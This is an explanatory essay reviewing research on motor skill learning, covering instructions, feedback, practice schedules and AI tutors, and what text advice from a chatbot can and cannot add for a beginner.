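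The wording mattered a little on the first day. The students missed by 38 centimeters when they thought about their arms, 34 when they thought about the club and 33 after the reminder about distance. Nevo and colleagues had not planned this day-by-day comparison, and they suggest that the less familiar instructions were more interesting at first. Thirty people were too few to rule out a small lasting effect, and since every student used all three instructions, the effects of one could have carried over to another. Even so, the largest gap between instructions was about half the improvement from practice.

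A more basic weakness is that many of these experiments didn't check whether people followed the instruction. *Manipulation checks in focus of attention research* (2025) found no such check in 53% of 78 recent protocols. A learner can read "watch the club" and still think about her elbows, so some of the unexplained variation between studies may come from people ignoring their instructions.

Telling people to focus on the effect of a movement is probably harmless and may help somewhat. The evidence no longer supports treating the idea that it helps as a general law of learning, and it gives little reason to think a chatbot could teach a movement much better by improving its wording.

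### Learning with and without rules

Related research concerns how many rules, if any, a learner should have in her head. In explicit learning, she can state what she is doing and why. *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped* (van der Veer, Verbecque and colleagues, 2022) defines implicit learning as improving without awareness and with little or no increase in what the learner can put into words. The worry is that explicit rules occupy working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once, and that under pressure she may fall back on them and lose her fluency.

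In a classic experiment published in 1992, the psychologist Richard Masters had beginners learn to putt a golf ball. Some followed detailed coaching instructions. Others had no instructions and called out random letters as they putted, which made it hard to work out rules for themselves. Under pressure, the instructed group faltered while the letter-callers kept improving. This may be weaker evidence against giving beginners a page of advice than it appears, because the letter-callers no longer had to call out letters during the pressure test, and that relief may account for part of their improvement.

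Later evidence for implicit learning is weaker than its popularity suggests. In a 2018 systematic review of sports skills, Kal and colleagues found only limited evidence that it makes movements more automatic, as judged by how well people perform while doing a second task. Most of that evidence came from studies with a considerable risk of bias. Barzyk and Gruber (2024), in *Motor learning in golf*, reviewed 52 randomized trials and favored errorless learning, a kind of implicit learning in which beginners start with very easy versions of a task so that they make few mistakes and have little reason to invent rules. But more than half the trials were too small to be reliable, and most tested novices on simple putts.

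Text can also carry some implicit instruction, because a single analogy can replace a list of rules. A basketball coach may tell a child to finish her shot as if she were reaching into a cookie jar on a high shelf. The child doesn't need to know the angle of her wrist or elbow. Van der Veer and colleagues count such analogies as a form of external focus, since the learner tries to reproduce the image. If Masters was right about pressure, a good analogy from a chatbot would help more than a list of correct statements about joints. That is a reasonable guess, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

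### Showing instead of telling

A demonstration shows the timing, shape and coordination of a movement all at once, while text has to describe them one after another. Video probably has an advantage for movements the learner has never seen, and participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues preferred it. However, watching a movement can also make people overconfident in their ability to do it.

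Few studies compare visual and spoken instruction directly. Van der Veer and colleagues reviewed 13 studies to compare the two for children, but only one study tested them against each other. In that study, a visual analogy produced better accuracy than a verbal one on both retention and transfer tests. The reviewers rated this as limited evidence and judged all 13 studies to be of low quality.

Barzyk and Gruber include one trial of learning by watching, in which Kim and colleagues divided 40 novice golfers into four groups for three days. One group watched putting, one imagined it, one physically practiced 60 putts a day and one did nothing. Only the groups that watched or physically practiced had improved significantly when retested. This suggests that watching can teach something without any practice, but no group learned from words, so the trial doesn't show whether watching works better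 than reading.

These trials can also miss large effects. In another putting trial in the same review, Frank and colleagues assigned 52 novices to mental practice, physical practice, a mixture of the two or a control group, and found no differences between the groups three days later. If a trial that size can't detect the benefit of practice, it has little chance of detecting the smaller difference between video and written instruction.

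Demonstrations and words probably help learners in different ways. A student watching an expert tie a knot sees two hands moving quickly and may not notice that they cross. A sentence telling her to watch for the crossing helps her notice it, and the video shows her what the sentence means. In the study by Schildt and colleagues, the video-only students kept up with the tutored ones at first, which suggests that a good video can cover much of what a beginner needs.

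### Single movements and long procedures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from movements that last a few seconds and have an obvious target. The learner can try again immediately, and researchers measure her error in centimeters or degrees. A long procedure can go wrong even if every movement in it is easy. Someone assembling complicated furniture may skip a step, use the wrong screw or fit a panel backward and not notice until an hour later. A clear list of steps would have helped her more than better attention to the screwdriver, which would not have prevented these mistakes.

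Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing what comes next helps people more than knowing how to correct their aim. In the serial reaction time task, people press keys in response to signals that follow a hidden repeating sequence. Mazzoni and Krakauer note that knowing the sequence can enhance unconscious learning on this task. In their own task, by contrast, people had to adapt their aim to a rotation, and knowing about the rotation did not speed up adaptation.

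Typing a sequence of keys is very different from a day of practical work, and studies of golf putts can't show that written steps improve long procedures. The trial by Hong and colleagues is closer to practical work. Its AI users got further but didn't finish more often. Because the trial tested planning and handling together, it can't show which of them the advice improved.

Instructions may also make a person lose track of her work if she has to look up each step while her hands are busy, so a long, complete answer could serve her worse than a short one. The studies of attention and implicit learning don't test this, because their instructions were either only a sentence or two long or given before practice began.

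### What a beginner can expect from text

Text advice should help most at the start of learning, as the three-stage account of skill also implies. The participants who learned about the rotated cursor corrected a 45° error in a single movement, which they could not have done by gradual adaptation. The student tying a surgical knot should likewise gain from learning that her hands must cross. A beginner who already knows the right strategy, perhaps from watching someone else, should gain much less.

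After that, her progress on any one movement should depend mainly on practice. The best wording might give her a small advantage, but a trial with a few dozen people would probably fail to detect it. If two groups practice a simple movement for weeks, one with a chatbot and one with a good video, their performance should become more similar as they practice.

The gap should last longer on tasks with many steps, since a beginner can keep running into new decisions that advice could help with. This prediction is less certain because it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Scoring planning and execution separately, as Chan and colleagues propose, would test it. If AI advice mostly reduces wrong choices, its value for a given task will depend on how many of the beginner's failures come from not knowing what to do.

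## Feedback, and who can see the mistake

After a learner tries what the instructions describe, she needs to find out how it went, and a chatbot is much less able to help with that than a teacher standing next to her.

A student tying a surgical knot gets some feedback without anyone's help. She sees the loops close, feels the thread tighten and notices if the knot slips. Researchers call this inherent feedback because it reaches her through her own senses. Augmented feedback comes from an outside source, such as a coach, a score or a buzzer.

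Augmented feedback can describe the result (knowledge of results) or the movement (knowledge of performance). In the darts example that Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) give in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, the score describes the result, while a comment on whether the thrower straightened her elbow enough describes the movement. For the student, "that knot slipped" is knowledge of results and "you pulled one end harder than the other" is knowledge of performance.

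A darts player can see where her dart landed, so she rarely needs anyone to tell her the result. But she may not know why it landed there, because her arm moves too fast for her to follow and she is looking at the board. In some tasks, the learner can't see the result right away either. A knot may look sound when she finishes it and come loose the next day.

### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984 the movement scientists Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter reviewed the research on feedback and argued that more of it often doesn't mean more learning. Feedback guides a learner toward the right movement while she is receiving it, but she can come to depend on it. Their view became known as the guidance hypothesis.

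Fujii and colleagues break the hypothesis into three assumptions. The first is that a learner who gets feedback after every attempt relies on it and neglects her own senses, so she does worse when it stops. The second is that a learner who gets feedback after only some attempts has to use her own senses on the others and connect what she feels with what she heard earlier. The third is that constant feedback makes her movements more erratic, because she keeps correcting errors too small to matter.

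The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Winstein and Schmidt published in 1990. People practiced moving a lever to reproduce a target pattern. Some saw their error after every attempt, and others after only half of them, with the feedback becoming less frequent over time. The two groups did about equally well during practice, but a day later, when neither got feedback, the group that had seen its errors half as often performed better.

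If this holds generally, chatbots could make learners too dependent on feedback, because a chatbot will give it after every attempt if asked. A student who sends a photograph of each knot and waits to be told whether it is right may never learn to judge a knot herself.

### When more feedback worked better

Later studies have not always agreed, especially when the movement has several parts to coordinate. In 1998 Wulf and her colleagues reported that people learning on a ski simulator did better with feedback throughout practice than with feedback half the time.

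Fujii and colleagues expected to confirm the guidance hypothesis but found the opposite. They had 20 people learn an unfamiliar way of reaching for a target, similar to a hook punch in boxing, with their eyes closed behind a mask. A tone grew louder as the elbow and shoulder strayed from the intended pattern. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice attempts, and ten heard it on every other attempt. The people who had always heard the tone made smaller errors when tested without it, both immediately afterward and the next day. Their movements were no more erratic than the other group's, which also counts against the idea that constant feedback leads to overcorrection.

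The task may explain the result. A person who can't see her arm and has never made the movement before can hardly tell whether her elbow is 10° off, so she would have learned almost nothing from practicing without the tone. In Winstein and Schmidt's task, people only had to control a lever, so they may have learned more from attempts without feedback.

It may also matter whether feedback is seen or heard. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024) describes a brain-imaging study by Ronsse and colleagues in which people who practiced with visual feedback showed more signs of depending on it than people who practiced with sound. If sound leaves more attention free for the body, a constant tone would harm learning less than a constant display.

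Marco-Ahulló and colleagues had 60 young adults practice balancing on a seesaw. A screen showed them how far they were from level on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of their attempts, depending on their group. A day later, only the group that saw the display on two-thirds of its attempts balanced better than before training. The group that saw it on every attempt got worse between the end of practice and the next day.

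The researchers took this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but the support is weak. The four groups did not differ significantly at any test, and none of the training carried over to a seesaw that tipped sideways. The researchers had also chosen the number of participants by assuming a very large effect, about 1.3 standard deviations. With about 15 people in each group, they had little chance of detecting a much smaller one.

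Small samples are a problem throughout this literature. According to Marco-Ahulló and colleagues, a recent meta-analysis of reduced feedback, presumably the one McKay and colleagues published in 2022, found that about three in four studies had too little statistical power and that conclusive results may have been more likely to be published. It did not confirm the guidance hypothesis.

So there is no good basis for telling learners to limit feedback to a particular percentage. The hypothesis is still a good reason to remove the feedback before testing what they have learned.

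### What reaches a chatbot

All of these experiments gave people accurate feedback, based on a sensor or a recording of what they had done, and varied only how often they received it. A chatbot can base its feedback only on what the learner reports or photographs, as with the wire on the laser.

An AI that relies on a learner's written descriptions can give feedback mostly on results. It can suggest why a student's knot slipped, but it can't tell her that her left hand lagged behind her right unless she already noticed, and a beginner usually hasn't. A video would show the lag, but neither a video nor a photograph shows how hard she pulled. She is therefore least able to ask for feedback on the mistakes she can't sense herself.

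A chatbot can partly work around this by asking questions, as a mechanic does over the telephone. If a knot can slip for only four or five common reasons, the student can check them one at a time without the model seeing her hands. This works less well when there are more possible causes, or when checking one of them takes judgment she lacks.

A chatbot also gives feedback only when the learner asks for it, which may help her learn a physical skill. *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning* (Williams, Tseung and Carnahan, 2017) reviews experiments in which people who decided when to get feedback or help usually learned more than people who got the same help on a schedule set for them. In the paper's own experiment, people traced a curve with a stylus that could push their hand back toward the line. Those who could choose this help used it for 36% of practice on average, but one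 person never asked for it and another asked for it in 11 of the 12 blocks.

Williams and colleagues also report that in earlier studies learners often preferred feedback after attempts they thought had gone well. That does little harm in a laboratory, where an instrument records the attempt and will show a fault the learner missed. But a student who wrongly believes her knot is good may see no reason to ask a chatbot about it, and if she does ask, she will probably describe a good knot.

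### How well models read raw evidence

Photographs avoid some of these problems if the model reads them correctly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks built on raw experimental data. OpenAI made it because older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

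DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results for tasks that OpenAI prepared from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. A model receives instrument readings and images such as microscope pictures and photographs of culture plates. It must interpret them, spot errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, earned 66.7% of the available points at a setting that allows extra reasoning, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

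That is fast progress, and a beginner with no one else to ask would probably rather have a model that earns two-thirds of the points than nothing. But she would have trouble catching its mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra told two patterns in an image apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong one. When it counted colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, ending about 12% above the reference count. In both cases, a reader who couldn't interpret the image herself would see a confident answer. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't make a model's judgment reliable in a laboratory.

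A novice's photographs would probably be harder to interpret than the benchmark's, which come from professionals who knew what to record. A novice may photograph the wrong thing or leave out the comparison sample that would have revealed the fault.

DeepTech also reports that AI Scientists' Last Exam, released two days after BioBasicsBench, connected seven models directly to automated laboratories in two cities. The models proposed experiments, such as mixing solutions to match a target color. Machines carried out the experiments and sent the measurements straight back to the models, so nobody had to describe or photograph anything. In some runs, the researchers secretly made the dispensing equipment inaccurate partway through. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 runs where this had a real effect.

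Claude and Kimi, a Chinese model, were among the models that failed to cope. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something in the system had changed, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed a similar inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered. Both models had accurate readings and didn't have to rely on a learner to report what happened, but they still had to work out what the readings meant. Their task involved a simple system that returned numbers, whereas many more things can drift when a person works at a bench, and most of them have no sensor.

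### Tutors that measure the movement

Some AI tutors receive the information that a chatbot lacks, and researchers have tested them in randomized trials. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) recruited 70 medical students with no surgical experience. The students removed a simulated brain tumor in virtual reality, holding a suction tool in the dominant hand and forceps in the other, while trying to minimize bleeding and damage. The simulator let them see and feel the operation and recorded how they moved the instruments.

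Each student made five practice attempts of five minutes, with a five-minute break after each, and then performed a longer, more realistic operation. During the breaks, 23 students got feedback from the AI tutor, 24 got it from a senior neurosurgery resident who had watched their screen remotely, and 23 got none and spent the time reflecting.

The tutor was a program that compared the student's recorded movements with an expert standard on four measures: how fast the simulated tissue bled, the greatest force she applied with the forceps, the distance between the tips of the two instruments, and how abruptly she moved the forceps. She had to meet the standard for bleeding and force before the tutor went on to the other two. Whenever she fell short, it played a recorded explanation with pictures or video. It did not converse with her, and it gave this feedback whether or not she had noticed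 her mistake.

A second program scored performance by rating the students' movements five times a second on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). During practice, the AI-tutored group rose from −0.57 to 0.14. The group with human instructors went from −0.60 to −0.62, and the group without feedback went from −0.53 to −0.56. In the realistic operation, the AI-tutored students scored 0.53 higher than the students with instructors.

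Experts who watched videos of that operation without knowing who had trained the students saw much less difference. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI-tutored students 4.63, the instructor-taught students 4.40 and the students without feedback 3.86. None of these differences was statistically significant. The interval for the difference between AI and instructors ran from −0.59 to 1.06, so the ratings are compatible with either kind of teaching being better.

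The scoring program probably favored the AI tutor. The same research group had built both programs, and both judged students by measurements from the same simulator, whereas the human instructors did not know what the tutor was measuring. Part of the large gain could therefore come from students practicing for something close to the test. That can't explain the whole gain, because the AI-tutored students also improved on eight measures that the tutor had not taught. The instructors were also at a disadvantage because they taught remotely from a standard script. The trial doesn't show how much skill the students would have retained a month later, since the final operation came in the same session as the practice.

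Teaching to four measurements can also have unintended effects. In a 2023 follow-up, the same group reported that AI-tutored students had become safer but also moved less efficiently, with slower hands. This is understandable, since the tutor corrected students who used too much force or moved too abruptly, and none of its four measures rewarded speed. A human teacher would probably have noticed a student becoming timid and told her to speed up.

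In 2025 Giglio and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested whether a person could add that kind of judgment. They randomly assigned 87 medical students to spoken feedback from an AI tutor, an instructor who repeated the tutor's words exactly, or an instructor who used the AI's assessment to tailor advice to the student. Students who received tailored advice did better than those who had only the AI tutor, in practice and in a realistic operation. Every group was measured on the same kind of simulator, so the benefit came from how the instructors used the measurements.

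For *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) screened more than 15,000 records and found only four studies, with 268 participants, that they could pool. Experts rated students with AI tutoring 0.20 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but that difference is too small to mean much in practice and depended on one study with a high risk of bias. The scoring program showed no significant difference. Students with AI tutoring also reported slightly more extraneous cognitive load, which is mental effort spent on how information is presented rather than on the task.

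Hanna and colleagues conclude that AI tutors do about as well as expert instructors in simulation and shouldn't replace them. Doing about as well would still be valuable in a country with few surgical teachers. But the finding provides very little evidence about chatbots, because these tutors relied on the computer simulation's continuous record of force, position and speed. A student practicing on fabric at home has no such record to give a chatbot.

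### A headset that shows the error

Augmented-reality headsets, which lay computer graphics over the wearer's view of the room, can make some of that measurement possible with real objects. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (November 2026), Sun, Zhu and Howard used one to train people to demonstrate a task so that a robot can learn it.

A robot of this kind learns by imitating examples. A person picks up an object by hand while the headset records the movement, and after 30 examples a learning program tries to reproduce the action with a robot arm. Sun and colleagues first showed in simulation that the robot can learn badly even when every example succeeds. When the demonstrations varied in just one of path, grip or timing, the robot's success rate was 70 percentage points lower on average than when all three stayed similar.

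A human demonstrator would have no reason to suspect this. She picked up the block every time, so the result looked perfect, and she wouldn't care that she had reached for it a little differently each time.

The researchers then recruited 20 people with no knowledge of robotics. Ten practiced 90 demonstrations with visual cues in the headset. A tube in the air marked the path and changed from green to red when the hand left it, colored layers on the object showed where to grip, and a bar showed whether the movement was too fast. The other ten practiced the same number without the cues. Everyone then recorded new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a new robot program on each person's demonstrations.

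With the practice object, the success rate of the trained group's robots rose from 14% before training to 75% afterward, while the comparison group's went from 17% to 15%. With a cube that the trained group had never handled with the cues on, the trained group's rate rose from 22% to 91%, and the comparison group's from 22% to 25%. On a longer task with two objects, the rates were 55% for the trained group and 0% for the comparison group.

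Ninety attempts taught the comparison group nothing that the robots could use. Practice corrects the mistakes a person can detect, but the results this group could see were always good, so nothing prompted them to change.

About two months later, the same people came back and recorded demonstrations for new tasks, with no cues and no refresher. In a task that required reaching around an obstacle, robots taught by the trained group succeeded 48.5% of the time, against 24.5% for the others. With five kinds of fruit, the average success rates were 84.6% and 45.6%. Because these tasks were new, the results can't show how much skill people had lost since training, but they show that a good deal of it had lasted and carried over.

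This result is some evidence against the strong form of the guidance hypothesis. The trained group got feedback during the movement on every practice attempt, which is supposed to be most likely to make people dependent on it, yet they performed well without it. However, no group saw the cues only half the time, so fewer cues might have worked even better.

The content of the feedback seems to have mattered more. Another ten novices did the same practice with an existing headset system that warned them about collisions, excessive speed and positions the robot couldn't reach. They kept these warnings on even while recording their final demonstrations, but their robots succeeded only 20%, 27% and 0% of the time on the three tasks. Sun and colleagues point out that the two systems differed in content as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't show that help before recording beats help during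 it. The warnings probably caught attempts that would have failed outright but missed the inconsistency that was making it harder for the robots to learn.

The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the study had only ten people per group, one robot and a handful of tabletop tasks. Experts also had to choose the path, grip and speed limit in advance, so someone had already worked out what the mistake was.

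Once worked out, the lesson was to move the same way every time, and a chatbot could have told the comparison group that. The trial had no group that got only the advice, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing what to aim for and how much from seeing each deviation as it happened. A text assistant can tell learners what to aim for if its training data or the user's question points to the right problem. It would need a camera or a sensor on the learner's hands to show them each deviation as it happens.

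## The amount and order of practice

Feedback is useful only if the learner tries again. Beginners usually improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a learning curve, which plots their times or errors against the number of attempts, typically drops steeply before flattening out.

### The power law of practice

In 1959 the British psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman popularized a formula for this curve, now known as the power law of practice. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, write it as

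T = a × P^(−b) + c

where T is the time the task takes and P is the number of times the person has done it. The constant c is the fastest time she could ever reach, a sets how far above it she starts, and b sets how quickly she improves. If b is 0.3, every doubling of practice cuts the time above the minimum by about 19%. A beginner gets that saving from her second attempt, but after 1,000 attempts she needs another 1,000 to get it again.

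Crossman's best-known data came from ten women with different amounts of experience operating cigar-making machines. Workers who had made more than ten million cigars still seemed to be getting slightly faster. Because he compared different workers, the veterans may have been faster partly because slower workers had left.

He explained the curve as a search. A worker varies her method a little, more or less by chance, and keeps any change that saves time. The better her method becomes, the less likely the next variation is to improve on it. If he was right, good instructions help because they give the learner a method she would otherwise have had to find.

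In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported that the power law fits the average of a group of learners, but an exponential curve fits the individual learners better. On an exponential curve, each attempt closes the same fraction of the gap between the learner and her limit, while on a power curve that fraction shrinks with practice. Evans, Brown and colleagues point out in *Refining the Law of Practice* that both formulas assume improvement steadily slows, but some people improve slowly at first and then speed up.

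Individual progress can also be uneven. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analyzed 25,280 individual curves from four mental tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several power curves joined end to end fitted the data better than a single one. At the joins, people usually got worse for a short time and then better than before, as one would expect if they were replacing a familiar method with a better one. Learners who take good advice partway through training might therefore slow down at first. It is less certain whether the same dip appears in manual skills.

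Speed is also only one measure of skill. Rosenbaum and Janczyk give the example of a violinist who has practiced a slow movement for years and has no wish to finish it sooner. But accuracy can follow a similar curve. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, reports that students got a given pitch right 65.6% of the time on their first practice, 70.4% on their fifth and 72.7% on their thirtieth. Part of the later gain may reflect who kept practicing, since fewer than one in eight practice sequences reached thirty repetitions.

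### A head start on an invented task

Suppose that someone assembling the same model of bookcase repeatedly takes 100 × (N + k)^(−0.3) minutes on attempt N, where k is 0 for a learner without instructions. Suppose also that good instructions help as much as five earlier attempts, so k is 5 for a learner who has them. For simplicity, the formula has no minimum time.

| Attempt | Without instructions | With instructions | Minutes saved |
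|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 5 | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| 10 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| 50 | 31 | 30 | 1 |

Instructions cut assembly time by 42% on the first attempt but by only about 3% on the fiftieth, a saving that a small study could not distinguish from zero. The length of a trial therefore partly determines how much uplift it finds.

A pass mark can sharpen the contrast. If success means finishing within an hour, the instructed learner passes on her first attempt and the other fails her first five. Both pass every time from the sixth attempt on, so a study that recorded only success or failure on those later attempts would find no benefit. Yet the instructed learner has saved nearly four hours over the fifty attempts, almost all of it early.

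The benefit shrinks here because the example assumes that instructions work like earlier practice. They might instead help the learner get more out of each attempt, perhaps by telling her what to check afterward. If she had no head start but her exponent were 0.35 instead of 0.3, both learners would take 100 minutes on the first attempt, but by the fiftieth she would take 25 minutes and the other learner 31. A study that measured only first attempts would miss this benefit entirely. A chatbot could plausibly help in both ways, since a learner can consult it before she starts and again after each failure.

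In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI users were quicker at one task but no more likely to finish the core sequence. The AI may have given them a head start, its advice may have helped with only some steps, or the result may be due to chance. Timing the same task repeatedly would distinguish these explanations better than counting who had finished by the end.

### Mixing tasks during practice

The order of practice can affect how much people learn, even when the number of attempts is the same. A student learning three surgical knots could tie the first one thirty times, then the second, then the third, which researchers call blocked practice. Or she could switch between them unpredictably, which they call random practice. Mixing tasks in this way tends to hurt performance at first and help later, an effect called contextual interference.

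A 1919 experiment by Pyle, described in *Contextual interference* (Lee and Simon, 2004), seemed to favor blocked practice. People sorted 150 numbered cards into 30 compartments. One group used one arrangement of compartments for 15 days and a second for the next 15, while another group switched arrangements daily. The first group was faster on almost every day, and Pyle concluded that it is better to form one habit before starting another. But he never tested the groups afterward under the same conditions, so he measured how well they performed during practice, not how much they had learned.

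Shea and Morgan ran the classic experiment on practice order in 1979. When a colored light came on, people picked up a tennis ball, knocked over three of six small wooden barriers and put the ball back, all as fast as possible. The task had three versions, each with different barriers to hit. Everyone made 54 attempts, 18 at each version. The blocked group finished one version before starting the next, while the random group never did the same version more than twice in a row.

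The blocked group was faster during practice. Shea and Morgan then retested half of each group after 10 minutes and the other half after 10 days, in both blocked and random order. The people who had practiced in random order were faster in every comparison, even when the test used the blocked order the other group had practiced in.

Lee and Simon add that the usual graphs of these results make blocked practice look smoother than it is. Each point averages early attempts at one version with early attempts at the others, which hides what happens when a person changes versions. Their attempt-by-attempt plot of data from a similar experiment shows that the blocked group's performance dropped markedly at attempts 19 and 37, when a new version began.

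Researchers have two main explanations for why mixing helps. Shea and Morgan thought that a learner who keeps switching between tasks compares them and so remembers each more distinctly. Lee and Magill argued that switching makes her forget her plan for a movement, so she has to rebuild it each time, as she will in a later test. Lee and Simon think both could be true. Under either explanation, the extra effort that slows her down in practice helps her learn.

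### From the laboratory to the playing field

Two 2024 meta-analyses of contextual interference each pooled tests given at least about a day after practice. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) covered 54 studies with 2,068 people, and *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) covered 34 studies with 1,421 people. The table gives the standardized mean differences, and positive numbers favor random practice. "Applied" studies took place in settings such as gym classes, golf practice and surgical training.

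| Test | All studies | Laboratory | Applied | Applied, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Transfer | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The overall advantages are moderately large but shrink to 0.43 and 0.40 without outliers. In applied settings, neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and a few extreme results account for most of the advantage. The estimates also depend on how the results are combined. When Czyż and colleagues averaged each retention study's results into one number before pooling the studies, the applied advantage was 0.35, and it was still 0.30 without outliers.

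One reason for the gap may be that laboratory tasks are simple to perform but hard to keep apart in memory, so mixing them adds a useful challenge. A real volleyball serve may already be challenging enough. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since the difference between laboratory and applied studies was not significant for transfer. For retention, age may explain some of the difference, because every study of older adults took place in a laboratory and almost no study of children did.

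Individual studies in sport can still show the classic pattern. In *Contextual interference effects on volleyball serve acquisition*, a trial with physical education students, the blocked group had the best total score at the end of practice (1,307, against 1,144 for the random group). The random group then scored higher than the blocked group on the later retention test (1,124 against 1,048), and by more on the transfer test (1,174 against 951).

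Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues have argued for years that the evidence for random practice in sport is too weak to base advice on. In *Advancing Contextual Interference* (2025), they object that Czyż and colleagues called the effect "robust" after rating most of the studies they reviewed as weak. They also say the two meta-analyses included studies whose groups may have differed before practice began, and left out several applied studies that had mostly found no benefit. Czyż and colleagues in turn criticize the earlier reviews by Ammar's team for skipping important databases and not registering their plans in advance.

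The two teams' estimates are closer than this exchange suggests. For transfer in sport, Ammar's team had estimated an advantage of 0.24, not far from the 0.37 that Czyż and colleagues found in applied settings, and neither was statistically significant. They disagree mainly about whether results from simple laboratory tasks justify a general claim. The applied figures are more relevant to someone learning practical work, and they support mixing tasks only as reasonable to try.

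### Spacing, and how fast skill fades

The gaps between practice sessions matter too, as Moulton and colleagues found with surgical residents. *Randomized controlled trial comparing the effectiveness of mass and spaced learning* reports a similar result from another microsurgery trial, in which the group with spaced sessions did better than the other group only on the test a month after training.

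The best length for the gaps is much less clear. According to *Surgery and technical skill decay*, researchers have tested sessions spaced from a day to months apart without finding an ideal interval. One study compared four weekly sessions with four monthly ones and found no difference. The groups in these comparisons had only 9 to 24 people each, so the studies could easily have missed a difference.

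Even well-learned skills fade without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. After a year, Schildt and colleagues' medical students had kept more than these estimates suggest, but they also retained speed better than quality. Someone who still works quickly after a long break may therefore be making more mistakes than before. The rate of loss varies widely between tasks, and occasional use during the break may slow it.

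### Small studies and missing failures

Small samples weaken nearly all of this evidence. The average retention study in the meta-analysis by Czyż and colleagues had 38 people, or 19 in each of two groups. If the true advantage of random practice is 0.43 standard deviations, a study of that size has only about a one in four chance of detecting it. The observed difference must be at least about 0.66 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so significant results will exaggerate the benefit.

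Motor behavior researchers rarely calculate in advance how many participants they need. *Low Prevalence of A Priori Power Analyses in Motor Behavior Research* reviews articles published in three journals between 2019 and 2021 and finds this calculation, called a power analysis, in only 13% of 636 studies. The studies without one had a median sample size of 17.5, yet 85% of them reported support for their main hypothesis.

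That success rate is too high to believe. McKay, Bacelar and Carter (2022), in *On the reproducibility of power analyses in motor behavior research*, cite an estimate that motor learning experiments published from 2012 to 2014 had an average power of between 21% and 57%. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. If power was similar a few years later, only 21% to 57% of the studies should have supported their hypotheses, even if every hypothesis was true. The most likely explanation is that many negative results went unpublished or that researchers reported whichever analysis supported their hypothesis.

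Neither of the 2024 meta-analyses corrected for this. Such a correction removed most of the apparent advantage of an external focus, so the figures for random practice may be too high as well. Czyż and colleagues also rated only three of the retention studies and two of the transfer studies as better than weak. Their checklist is strict, but the faults they found with it are basic, such as not reporting how many people dropped out.

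*Identifying motor learning deficits in neurological conditions*, a review of studies that compare patients with healthy people, still finds that samples tend to be under 20. Barzyk and Gruber suggest that researchers who can recruit only a few people should compare fewer groups. This is sensible, but two groups of 20 would still be too small to detect most of the effects in question.

### What a written plan can change

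Practice plans are easy to put into words. A student who asks a chatbot how to learn three knots can get a schedule that mixes them, spreads the sessions over several weeks and includes a refresher a few months later. The schedule costs almost nothing and, unlike feedback on her hand movements, doesn't require the model to see anything. She might well not choose it herself, since practicing one knot at a time goes more smoothly and finishing in one afternoon is more convenient.

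The benefit of mixing tasks is uncertain for two reasons. The applied evidence is weak, and the experiments assigned people to schedules, often with a researcher watching, while a student working alone may abandon a plan that makes her feel clumsy. A chatbot can explain why the clumsiness is worth putting up with, but she still has to do the practice.

In the bookcase example, the learner without instructions needs about 55 attempts to get down to 30 minutes. The learner with excellent instructions needs about 50, which take her roughly 32 hours.

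## Performing with guidance and learning the skill

Someone who needs only one bookcase wants it to stand up and can keep the instructions open while she works, so she has little reason to care how fast she could build her fiftieth. A professional furniture assembler needs to be able to work without the instructions after learning from them. Someone with a robot that can build bookcases may need neither the instructions nor the skill.

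Help from an AI system can lead to guided performance, retained skill, or automation. Guided performance means completing a task while the help is available. Retained skill is what a person can still do without the help, which a retention test measures. Automation means the AI system does the task itself when asked. A study can find a large effect on one of these and no effect on another.

### Instructions at the scene of an accident

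Emergencies are a good place to study guided performance because most bystanders have never done the task and have no time to practice. Goralnick, Chaudhary and colleagues (2018) recruited 465 members of the public at a sports stadium in Massachusetts for *Effectiveness of instructional interventions for hemorrhage control readiness for laypersons*. Each person had to apply a tourniquet, a band that stops severe bleeding from a limb, in a simulated emergency. The researchers randomly assigned people to get no help, printed flashcards, an audio kit with flashcards, or a one-hour in-person course beforehand.

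Without help, 16% of participants applied the tourniquet correctly. The rate was 19.6% with flashcards, 23% with the audio kit and 88% after the course. Neither the flashcards nor the audio kit was significantly better than no help. The risk ratio for the audio kit was 1.4 (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.4), so the kit may have had no effect or may have doubled people's chances of success.

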